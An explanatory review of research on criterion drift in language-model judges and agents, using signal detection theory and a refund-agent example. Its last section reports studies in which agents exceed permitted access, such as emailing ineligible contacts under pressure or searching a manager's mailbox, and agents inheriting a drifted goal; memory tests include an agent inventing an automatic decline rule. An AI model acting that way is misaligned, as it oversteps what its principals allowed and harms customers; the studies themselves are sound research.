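# Measuring criterion drift in language model agents that apply a fixed policy repeatedly

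## What is criterion drift, and why can an approval rate not reveal it?

Criterion drift is a change over time in how much evidence a decision-maker requires before giving a particular verdict, while the written policy stays the same. Examination boards have long known that someone who grades hundreds of essays against one mark scheme may grade the last batch more harshly or more generously than the first. The same problem arises when a language model applies one policy to thousands of cases. Here, an agent is a language model system that makes decisions or takes actions over many steps or cases. A judge is a language model that scores or classifies material against a rubric or policy, and a verdict is one decision on one case. A system that approves or denies refunds is both an agent and a judge.

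PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that Amazon's cloud division had added such systems to its customer service products. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models check the work of agents, gives an example of the rules they might follow. Its eight rules for an online retailer require the agent to verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the refund policy for that item, confirm eligibility before moving money, and escalate the case if the customer is not eligible. Rules like these don't specify whether a blurred photograph is enough to support a customer's claim that a lamp arrived broken. The agent has to decide that each time, and its answer can change while the written policy stays the same.

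Suppose that a retailer's agent approved 66% of requests in January and 71.9% in June under the same policy. The two percentages alone don't show whether the agent became more lenient.

### Separating the criterion from sensitivity

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, distinguishes an agent's criterion from its sensitivity. In this framework, each request presents some amount of evidence for approval, and the agent approves when that amount exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Valid requests carry more evidence on average than invalid ones, but the two groups overlap because honest customers sometimes lose their receipts and dishonest ones sometimes submit forgeries. Sensitivity is how well the agent separates valid from invalid requests, wherever the cut-off lies.

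Two rates are enough to estimate both. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of valid requests that the agent approves, and let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of invalid requests that it approves. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The value d′ measures sensitivity, as the distance between the two groups in units of their spread. The value c locates the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the agent holds out for more evidence than the midpoint, and a negative c means that it approves on less. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use these formulas for decisions about whether to act at all, with a warranted action as the hit. The sign of c depends on that choice. Mazaheri and Mazaheri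 (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, count the flagging of an error as a hit, so in their results a higher c means a more lenient judge.

In January the refund agent approves 90% of valid requests and 10% of invalid ones, which gives d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0. By June it approves 95% of valid requests and 18% of invalid ones. z(H) is then 1.64 and z(F) is −0.92, so d′ is still 2.56, but c has fallen to about −0.36. The agent distinguishes valid requests from invalid ones as well as it did in January, but it now approves requests on weaker evidence.

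Accuracy would not have signaled a problem either. If 70% of requests are valid, then for every 10,000 requests the June agent approves 350 more valid ones and 240 more invalid ones, which raises the share of correct verdicts from 90% to 91.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrongful refund costs compared with a wrongful denial. That decision belongs to the retailer, but nobody made it in this case.

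Two models can also have nearly equal accuracy while making opposite errors. Dong and colleagues compared two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark of decisions about whether to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on cases that need the tool and cases that don't) was 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

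Severity, a related idea from educational measurement, is a rater's tendency to give lower scores, or fewer approvals, than others would for the same cases. Leniency is the opposite. Criterion drift instead compares a rater with its own past. Common agreement statistics can miss both severity and drift. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score student essays. Each model's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation measures whether two raters put essays in a similar order, so it does not change when one rater takes the same number of points off every essay.

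*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests fairly directly whether d′ and c can be separated when the decision-maker is a language model. Six open-weight models, each before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt stated. On average, c moved by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14, with no consistent direction in d′, so the separation holds approximately. The result also means that the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. Adding "most of our customers are honest" to the refund agent's instructions could lower its criterion without any change to the policy.

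Lowering the cut-off might be rational in the narrow sense that it reduces total errors. When d′ = 2.56 and 70% of requests are valid, total errors are lowest at c = ln(0.3/0.7)/2.56, or about −0.33, which is close to the June agent's cut-off.

The formulas assume that evidence varies equally among valid and invalid cases, but language models can violate this assumption. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a version of the theory that allows unequal variances to three small models answering factual questions. The slope, which would be 1 if the variances were equal, was between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, a change in cut-off alone that raised the refund agent's false alarms from 10% to 18% would raise its hits only to about 93.3%. The simple formula would then give a d′ of 2.42, and an analyst would wrongly report a loss of sensitivity. Cacioli also found that temperature,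 the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, changed both the criterion and measured sensitivity, so it cannot be used to adjust strictness alone.

### One total, several causes

The overall approval rate A mixes the two rates in proportion to v, the share of requests that are valid:

A = vH + (1 − v)F

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for the share of answers that a judge marks as correct. With v at 70%, the approval rate is 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%, in January and 0.665 + 0.054, or 71.9%, in June. But the equation has three unknowns on the right and one observed number on the left. An unchanged agent, still at 90% and 10%, produces the same 71.9% if the valid share rises to about 77.4%, perhaps because a courier damaged more parcels that month.

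That would be a change in case mix, the proportions of easy, borderline and invalid cases arriving in a given period. Here are some ways of reaching the two totals, with the number of invalid requests the agent approves per 10,000 received.

| Situation | Valid share | H | F | d′ | c | Total approved | Invalid requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 66.0% | 300 |
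| Criterion falls | 70% | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 | 71.9% | 540 |
| Valid share rises | 77.4% | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 71.9% | 226 |
| Invalid requests harder to detect | 70% | 90% | 29.7% | 1.82 | −0.37 | 71.9% | 890 |
| Criterion and valid share both fall | 62.3% | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 | 66.0% | 678 |

Three of these rows have the same total approval rate, 71.9%, but their wrongful refunds range from 226 to 890. The last row is arguably worse for the retailer. Its approval rate has not changed since January, because the effects of a lower criterion and a poorer supply of requests cancelled out, but wrongful refunds have more than doubled.

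A statistical correction alone does not make the total reliable. Lee and colleagues rearrange the equation to recover the true share of valid requests, v = (A − F)/(H − F), with H and F estimated from cases that people have labelled. Their method works even if the valid share differs between the labelled cases and the live ones, but H and F must describe the judge as it is now. In the drifted case, using January's rates with June's total gives 77.4% valid requests instead of the true 70%, because the agent's greater leniency is counted as a rise in valid requests.

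Having a second judge look for bad approvals does not help much either, unless someone knows how many that judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, considers a judge that catches roughly a fifth of defects. If this judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it also flags sound cases. If it flags nothing, the formula gives no bound on the true rate.

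Knowing H and F for each month is much better than knowing A, but either rate can also move because the mix of cases within its group has changed. Suppose three-quarters of valid requests are easy, with 99% approved, and a quarter are borderline, with 63% approved. The overall hit rate is 90%. If half of the valid requests are borderline the next month, the hit rate drops to 81%, even though the agent has done nothing different. The fourth row of the table has a similar problem. If forged receipts get better while the agent's cut-off stays the same, c still falls to −0.37, because c is measured from a midpoint that has moved. Dong and colleagues point out more generally that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples behind it. This is the reason for using anchor cases, which are fixed cases with trusted reference verdicts that a judge decides again at intervals.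 Many-facet Rasch models, which place case quality and rater severity on one scale, also need cases that link one period to the next.

### What kind of change, and where it starts

In the strict sense, drift changes the criterion but not sensitivity, and it can be gradual or sudden. The refund agent's false-alarm rate might rise from 10% to 12%, then 15%, then 18% over several months, or it might jump from 10% on Tuesday to 18% on Wednesday. Monthly averages make these patterns hard to tell apart, which matters because the date of a sudden change can help an investigator find its cause. Drift can also make an agent either stricter or more lenient, though people tend to imagine it becoming more lenient.

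Random inconsistency differs from drift in that it has no trend. The agent might approve a request at noon when it would have denied the identical request at one o'clock. If the cut-off varies randomly from case to case by half the spread of the evidence, the average criterion stays at 0 while measured d′ falls from 2.56 to 2.29, so inconsistency can look like a loss of skill. Collecting repeated verdicts on the same case reveals the inconsistency. Averaging those verdicts removes the random variation but leaves any bias in place. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made a judge's essay marks more stable without making them more accurate.

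A loss of sensitivity raises both kinds of error. If the agent starts approving 80% of valid requests and 20% of invalid ones, c stays at 0 and d′ drops to 1.68. With 70% valid requests, the overall approval rate falls from 66% to 62%, and a manager watching only that rate would probably suspect that the agent had become stricter. If the manager responded by lowering the criterion, the agent would approve even more invalid requests.

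The retailer may also change its policy deliberately. If it extends its returns window from 30 days to 60, a request on day 45 becomes valid, so the agent ought to approve it and the reference verdicts have to change too. A stricter scoring prompt written for the same policy is a less clear case. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied such a change alongside a silent switch from one version of Google's Gemini model to another. Unlike an unannounced model update, a stricter prompt is intentional, at least from the retailer's side, but either can change the scores on a dashboard while the product under review stays the same. Distinguishing intended changes from accidental ones requires a record of who changed what and when.

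An agent's criterion can change because of its context, the text it has before it when it decides, including its instructions and earlier verdicts. Temkit (2026) found in *AMEL* that five earlier verdicts leaning one way shifted later ones as much as fifty did. The criterion can also change because of stored memory, the notes an agent carries from one session to the next. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful memories, includes a scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who had signed for their goods. In another scenario, an agent becomes stricter after picking up a forum claim about dishonest customers, and automatically declines refund-only requests from any account with a return rate above 15%.

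A longer prompt may alter an agent's behaviour whatever it contains, so not every effect of memory is drift of this kind. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore compares an agent with no memories, one with neutral memories and one with biased memories that have no legitimate bearing on the request. It counts an effect as drift only if the biased memories degrade the agent's actions significantly more than the neutral ones do.

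The third place is the model version, which changes when the model or its scoring instructions are replaced or updated. Such a change can affect more than the criterion. In Laubrock's comparison, the later training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. For the refund agent, how long each influence lasts gives a rough test of where drift comes from. Opening a fresh conversation removes the effect of earlier verdicts but not of stored notes, and deleting the notes does not remove the effect of an updated model.

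### A different "criteria drift"

The similar term "criteria drift" has another meaning in research on language model evaluation. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, use it to describe people changing their minds about what they want as they grade outputs. They watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks on a model's output. The task was to extract well-known names from tweets. Five participants wanted to add new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Two at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns.

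That relaxation has the same effect on verdicts as a lower criterion. But these people were still working out their policy by looking at examples. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Their later standard may well have been better. The refund agent isn't free to revise its standard this way, because the retailer has already fixed the policy. If the agent moves away from that policy, it makes a change that nobody with authority over the policy chose.

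## Do earlier verdicts in a conversation change later ones?

Companies often run many cases through one conversation with a model, because opening a new conversation for each case costs more. A refund agent that works this way has its earlier verdicts in context when it decides the next request. After denying ten requests in a row, it might decide the eleventh differently than if that request had come first. Its criterion could then shift within an hour, even though the policy and the model stay the same.

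### Histories of five to fifty verdicts

In *AMEL*, Temkit tested this with 84,088 calls to twelve models. The models answered yes-or-no questions in three domains: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each domain had 21 test cases, split equally between clearly good, borderline and clearly bad. Every model judged each case ten times in a fresh conversation and ten more times after each kind of history.

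The histories held 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier cases with their verdicts. The verdicts were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest. Temkit assembled the histories in advance and made their verdicts correct, so a mostly-"no" history consisted mostly of cases that deserved rejection.

Temkit reports that a conversation history moved verdicts towards "no" by about five percentage points on average. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, case and history, the most common verdict differed from the one in a fresh conversation. The figure was 29.3% for code review and 6.4% for meals. Chance must account for some of these reversals, because the models ran with randomness switched on, but repeated fresh verdicts on the same case agreed about 97% of the time.

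Verdicts shifted most on cases where a model was already unsure. The average shift was 13.5 points where the fresh verdicts were most divided, and 4.1 points where all of them agreed. For the refund agent, this would mean that earlier verdicts affect requests with blurred photographs more than requests with a clear receipt. But about 7% of all responses contained no clear yes or no, and Temkit calculates that if all of these had gone against the effect, the effect would have been about a seventh as large.

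Balanced histories also shifted verdicts by 10.1 points, almost as much as mostly-"no" histories did (11.3 points). To test whether conversation length was responsible, Temkit gave two small models 50 factual questions and answers before the code review cases, in place of earlier verdicts. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect in these two models therefore came from having judged other cases, regardless of what those verdicts were.

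### Which way did the verdicts move?

The direction of the shift is much less certain than its size. Temkit's bias score is the change in the share of verdicts that match a target answer, which is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced one. The average scores were +5.3 points after mostly-"yes" histories, −11.3 after mostly-"no" histories and −10.1 after balanced ones. By this definition, the two negative scores mean fewer "no" verdicts, so all three kinds of history made the models more lenient. The reported five-point shift is the average of the three scores, which mixes changes in "yes" verdicts with changes in "no" verdicts. If all three are counted as changes in "yes" verdicts, the average is an increase of about nine points.

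Temkit's discussion gives the opposite interpretation of the scores, that mostly-"no" and balanced histories both push models towards "no". That would be right if the score always measured the change in "yes" verdicts, but the raw counts fit the score's definition instead. In fresh conversations, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten. After ten mostly-"no" turns, it approved the same comment ten times out of ten, which Temkit's table scores as −1. Four other comments show the same reversal. In code review, the probability that Nano's answer would begin with "yes" started at 13% and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories, and Llama 3.2 3B behaved the same way. These details suggest a shift towards leniency, but the direction will stay unsettled until someone recomputes it from the responses that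 Temkit released.

A shift towards "yes" can bring verdicts closer to the right answer. In fresh conversations, Nano approved 13% of the code samples, while Temkit's labels marked a third of them as clearly good. Even if all of Nano's approvals went to those good samples, it approved at most about 39% of them. This figure is rough because outside raters agreed poorly on the code labels. Such strictness seems common. Dong and colleagues could locate the criterion well in 21 open models, and 18 of those gave fewer "yes" answers to proposed actions than the evidence warranted. A verdict from a fresh conversation is a useful baseline for measuring change, but not a reference verdict for judging correctness.

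### Does the shift grow?

On average, 50 earlier verdicts moved a model's standard no further than 5 did, though they should have if the standard drifted gradually. Temkit's fitted line changes by about 0.2 points over the 45 additional turns, which is indistinguishable from zero. Balanced histories were an exception, with a slightly larger effect as they got longer. Llama 3.2 3B was another in code review, where the probability of "yes" rose between 5 and 50 turns by another 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and 13 points after mostly-"yes" ones. Temkit didn't test histories of one to four turns, so the shift could have come with the first verdict or built up over the first five.

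Temkit also argues that five one-sided verdicts are enough to shift later ones wherever they appear in a long conversation. Its experiment tested the same two small models with five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50 turns. Verdicts on code review cases shifted by 36 to 39 points in each arrangement. But a fully balanced history of 50 turns had already shifted these models by 30 and 45 points on the same cases, about 37 on average, so the five one-sided turns may have added nothing.

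In a separate test, three small models judged all 21 cases of a domain in a single conversation, with their earlier verdicts still in context, which is closer to how an agent works. In one version, the clearly good cases came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14, where the clearly bad cases begin. Temkit describes this rise as bias that reinforces itself, but a judge with a perfectly steady criterion would have produced much the same rise. Temkit concedes in an appendix that the design cannot separate the two explanations.

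The same experiment also includes a comparison between each verdict and the fresh verdicts on the same case, which is a better test. In the sorted order, the average shift from the fresh verdicts was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that the rise came mostly from the mix of cases, although opposite shifts early and late in the sequence could have cancelled out. When Temkit mixed good and bad cases together, verdicts differed from the fresh ones by 11.6 points on average, but with no significant trend from the first case to the last. There is no good evidence of creep within a run of 21 cases, which is short for an agent that handles thousands.

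### One earlier audit made judges more lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri studied the effect of a single earlier task instead of a long history. Their judges checked step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and reported either that a solution was correct or where it first went wrong. Human annotators had already checked the solutions, so any error a judge reported in a correct one was a false alarm. In the main condition, the context also included a finished episode in which the same model had audited and then repaired a different solution. The request to check the new solution was identical, character for character, in every condition.

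Any earlier text might change a model's behaviour, so the comparison condition included an earlier exchange of the same length about a task other than auditing. Relative to this filler, the audit episode lowered false alarms for all three models under all five wordings of the instructions, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. With the main wording, the reductions were 4.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 8.8 for Ministral-3-14B. The filler itself raised false alarms by 1.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B and had no clear effect on the other two models.

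Fewer false alarms could mean better judgment or a greater reluctance to report errors, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri also measured how often the judges caught errors in faulty solutions. Compared with no earlier context, one audit episode cut Ministral's false alarms from 69.1% to 62.6%, and its detection of faulty solutions fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. If a reported error in a faulty solution counts as a hit, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of 1.37 without the episode and 1.40 with it, while c rises from −1.18 to −1.02. The judge separated good solutions from bad ones about as well as before, but it required more evidence to report an error.

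The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and in 13 of them the change remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. No change in d′ was significant after correction, but a small gain in sensitivity remains possible, because d′ rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations and the smallest change the design could detect was twice as large for d′ as for c.

The more lenient setting was often the more accurate one. One of the two researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms from the condition without earlier context and judged that 41 were wrong, eight reflected a stricter but defensible reading, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the reference label. In one case, Ministral reported a multiplication error but also stated that the result was correct. Nobody checked the researcher's readings independently. Balanced accuracy was also higher in the more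 lenient setting in all 15 combinations, though only six of the increases remained significant after correction.

As with refunds, the value of the change depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If correct and faulty solutions are equally common, the change helps Ministral overall as long as a missed fault is less than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the limit is closer to two times.

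Mazaheri and Mazaheri say their finding contradicts *AMEL*. If verdicts drift towards the tone of what came before, an audit that reported an error should make a judge stricter, but in Ministral such an audit lowered false alarms by 4.1 to 5.9 points more than ordinary episodes did. This argument assumes that Temkit's account of the drift's direction is right. If that account is wrong and the definition of the bias score is right, the two studies agree, because in both, models that had just rejected something became more willing to accept what followed. The test also worked properly in only one model. In Qwen3.6-27B, 37 of 50 supposed repairs still ended by declaring the solution correct, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed the additional leniency reliably with only one wording.

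The main effect does not extend to every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma 4 models beforehand because they did not respond even to explicit instructions to be lenient or strict. In one of them, the audit episode raised false alarms by 1.6 points.

### When the earlier score concerns the same case

A customer who has been refused may send the same request again with a better photograph, and the agent may see its earlier denial in the file. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied this situation with eight judges, which scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

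Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score, which was always a failing one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B's barely moved. The experiment did not test whether a high earlier score would make the judges more lenient. The prompt also added an attempt number along with the score, which may have caused part of the effect.

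Kapetanovic and colleagues describe the response as threshold-like: the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its value. On one story, which they selected because the effect was strong, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when an earlier score was present. The probability that its score began with the digit 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, though, the same model's score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score, a difference of nearly 0.8 between the lowest and highest values tested. The threshold pattern is therefore not a general rule, even for GPT-4.1.

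The same researchers took 441 messages from a commercial compliance system, each with a human label. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when given only the message, and 11.3% when also given the wrong label. For messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a false label, and GPT-4.1 changed 17 of its 167 correct verdicts to match it. Telling the model to disregard earlier results removed the average loss of accuracy on this task, but left the effect on the summary's numerical scores about as large as before.

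### When stronger or weaker cases come first

Earlier cases can also act as a standard of comparison. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate how relevant documents were to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either all highly relevant or all irrelevant, and ended with documents whose true rating was 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored the later documents lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. Psychologists call this threshold priming, and earlier research had found it in human assessors.

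The effect pushes later scores away from the quality of the earlier cases, so an adequate refund request would look weak after a series of perfectly documented ones. A visible failing score, in contrast, pulls the next score towards itself. The larger Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, showed the first effect only in the shortest batches. In batches of 16 documents, it gave slightly higher scores after the highly relevant ones.

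A more recent experiment is closer to the refund agent's work. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao et al. (2026) gave models written rules and records of past cases, then asked for a verdict on one borderline case. They varied the facts of the past cases separately from the recorded outcomes. The facts produced a contrast in the same direction as threshold priming, even though the models had an explicit policy.

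Studies with long histories usually change the earlier cases and the earlier verdicts together. *Judged in Company* (2026) varies them separately for models that judge several items in one batch. Replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of later decisions, depending on the model and on whether the task was grading or judging harmful content. Replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9–26%. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the models always gave their most probable answer. However, the percentages count changes in either direction, and if equal numbers went each way, the judge would be inconsistent without having drifted.

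### Base rates and rare categories

A run of approvals might also lead a model to infer that most requests are valid and so lower its criterion. Temkit rejects gradual learning of this kind because fifty turns had no more effect than five. That argument is weaker than it looks, since most of the learning would happen early. An observer who starts with no expectation should estimate the approval rate at 83% after nine approvals in ten cases, and at only 88% after 45 in fifty. The balanced histories are a better objection, because they moved verdicts by ten points but should have little effect on a model that expected an even split.

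Models change their answers when a prompt states the base rate, but by the wrong amount. Laubrock compared these shifts with what probability theory requires. If the stated share of AI-written texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a given text is AI-written should be multiplied by 16, which adds 2.77 to the log-odds. The six models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 before assistant training, but five of them moved by 3.67 to 10.93 after it. The low end of that second range multiplies the odds by about 39, and the high end by more than 50,000. This is partly because the trained models gave more extreme answers in general. The shift also depended on phrasing, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in one Gemma 3 model when the sentence named the share of human texts first. A true remark about how rare fraud is could therefore move a refund agent's criterion much further than the fact justifies.

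People respond to rarity differently, in a way that would produce real creep. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that participants started calling purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer. When threatening faces became rarer, participants started to see neutral ones as threatening. A content moderator with this tendency would start removing merely rude posts as abusive ones disappeared, and would become stricter as the forum improved.

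There seems to be no published test of this in large language models. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reports the closest one, on a standard AI model for learning sequences. As one category became less common, that model favoured the category that was now in the majority, which is the opposite of what people do. The evidence from language models is mixed. Chen and colleagues' models rated middling documents as more relevant when relevant ones had been absent, which resembles the human pattern, whereas Laubrock's models answered "AI" less often when told that AI texts were rare. A direct test would have a model judge several hundred posts in one conversation while abusive posts became steadily less common. It would then compare the verdicts on a fixed set of borderline posts with those from a conversation in which the proportion of abusive posts stayed the same.

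### Creep or step?

| Study | What the model saw first | Direction | Largest or typical effect | Shape | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temkit | 5–50 verdicts on other cases | Unsettled, probably lenient | 15.3% of most common verdicts changed | Present by 5 turns, then flat on average | GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.2; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; DeepSeek V4 Flash; four small open models |
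| Mazaheri and Mazaheri | One audit and repair | Lenient | 2.8–11.5 points fewer false alarms | Immediate; longer histories untested | Qwen3.6-27B and 35B-A3B, Ministral-3-14B |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A failing score for the same text | Strict | Up to 0.71 points out of 5 | Often a step | GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, five open models |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 or 8 strong or weak documents | Away from the earlier cases | Significant in most settings | Present after 4 documents | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models |
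| Laubrock | A sentence stating the base rate | Towards the stated share | Up to 3.9 times the correct shift | Immediate | Six open models with 4–12 billion parameters |

Most of these effects are already present at the first measurement, which fits a sudden step better than gradual creep. But the study designs favour that conclusion, because only *AMEL* varied the length of the history over a wide range, and its histories never exceeded 50 turns. The clearest sign of continued growth is in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models tested.

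Long conversations can also gradually reduce accuracy. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even when the questions stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was only 10–14%, compared with 82–86% when a verified summary replaced the dialogue. The models were answering reasoning questions rather than giving verdicts under a policy, and the results do not separate changes in criterion from changes in sensitivity. Still, they suggest that an agent's ability to tell valid requests from invalid ones could collapse long before a slow shift in its criterion became detectable.

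Neither *AMEL* nor the audit study appears to have been replicated on models from late 2026. In *AMEL*, the average score was 12.0 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, 3.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, so stronger models may be steadier. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri had the two Qwen models reason before answering, the effect of the audit episode shrank in absolute terms, to just over one point. But false alarms were also much rarer with reasoning on, and the episode still removed nearly a fifth of them.

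*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on newer judges, though it covers twelve other biases. Across those tests, the median for five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7 changed verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

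## Does the standard move over long tasks, stored memories and model updates?

The experiments on earlier verdicts stop at about 50 turns, but a refund agent in service may run for months, keep notes between days and change model versions several times. Researchers have reported "drift" in all of these conditions, but they use the word for different failures. To show that a standard has moved, a study must have an agent decide the same or equivalent cases at different times under the same written policy, and most studies of long-running agents measure something else.

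### The 73-interaction figure

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that agents start to drift after a median of 73 interactions. This widely cited figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows in which several agents work together on tasks such as compliance monitoring. Rath did not observe any deployed agents. The simulated agents imitated GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the simulation's own settings determined which answers were correct.

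The measure is an index of 12 quantities, including the similarity of outputs over time, the order of tool calls and the rate of human intervention. A score of 1 means perfect stability, and drift starts when the index falls below 0.85. Another well-known result, a 42% fall in task success, is the relative difference between success rates of 87.3% in stable simulated systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. The index also falls faster over time, from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 after 300. These results all follow from how Rath set up the simulation, so they aren't evidence that real agents degrade in the same way. The index would also be a poor measure of criterion drift, because it mixes changes in standard with changes in wording, speed and coordination.

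### Agents under pressure

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested DeepSeek's chat model at a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 contacts on file. The agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In one version of the database, only 14 contacts met all three conditions. A manager then sent three or six messages demanding that the updates reach more people, but never permitted the agent to relax a condition.

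When the agent's instructions listed the conditions, it contacted ineligible people in 2 of 15 runs after three messages and in 4 of 15 after six. When the instructions left the conditions out, it did so in 13 of 15 runs after six messages, and in one run it wrote to 220 people. Voroshilov's summary compares the 2 runs after three messages with the 13 after six, but at the same level of pressure, six messages, the counts are 4 and 13.

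An agent that never received the conditions has no written policy to drift from, so those 13 runs show the effect of a missing instruction. The runs with written conditions come closer to criterion drift. But the difference between two and four runs could easily be chance, so they don't show that more pressure moved the agent further. The agent's searches changed much more than its emails. In all 15 runs with six messages and written conditions, it made at least one search that dropped a condition, though it usually contacted only eligible people. A refund agent could similarly start looking for grounds to make exceptions while its verdicts stay the same.

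The condition that the agent dropped depended on the firm's data. In the database with 14 eligible contacts, ignoring investor status would have raised the number to 94 and ignoring consent would have raised it to 140, and the agent ignored investor status. In another database, ignoring investor status gave only 19 contacts, and there the agent ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the legal weight of a condition played no part. The agent's choice in the first database suggests otherwise, because it kept the consent rule even though ignoring it would have added more contacts.

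Agents also exceed their authorization without any pressure. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with an adequate permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. An agent drafting a follow-up email, for example, might search a manager's mailbox for background. Fixed rules counted a run as drift if it contained any forbidden tool call. Over 25,207 runs, the drift rate ranged from 3% for one Llama 4 model to 61% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers kept a task only if an agent used the forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, so these rates don't estimate how often agents exceed their authorization in ordinary work.

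This study measures whether an agent commits a violation within one task, not whether its standard changes between tasks. If anything, the results suggest a steady tendency. In the three models with the highest violation rates, a task that produced a violation at least once did so in 83–86% of repeated runs. Agents tended to exceed the scope of a request in the second half of a task, but this may not reflect a loosening standard. The temptations appear only after certain permitted steps, so their timing depends partly on where the designers placed them.

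In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested agents over a longer run of decisions. The agents managed a stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from others urged them to favour low-emission companies. The researchers measured drift as the share of the budget in stocks that served the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, that share stayed close to zero for every model except the older GPT-4o mini.

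The same models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. With slightly less explicit instructions, GPT-5 mini struggled too. Following the wrong goal is a larger failure than requiring slightly less evidence, so these results are at best indirect evidence about whether a criterion drifts. They do suggest that if a retailer switches models mid-conversation, the new model could pick up the old one's habits.

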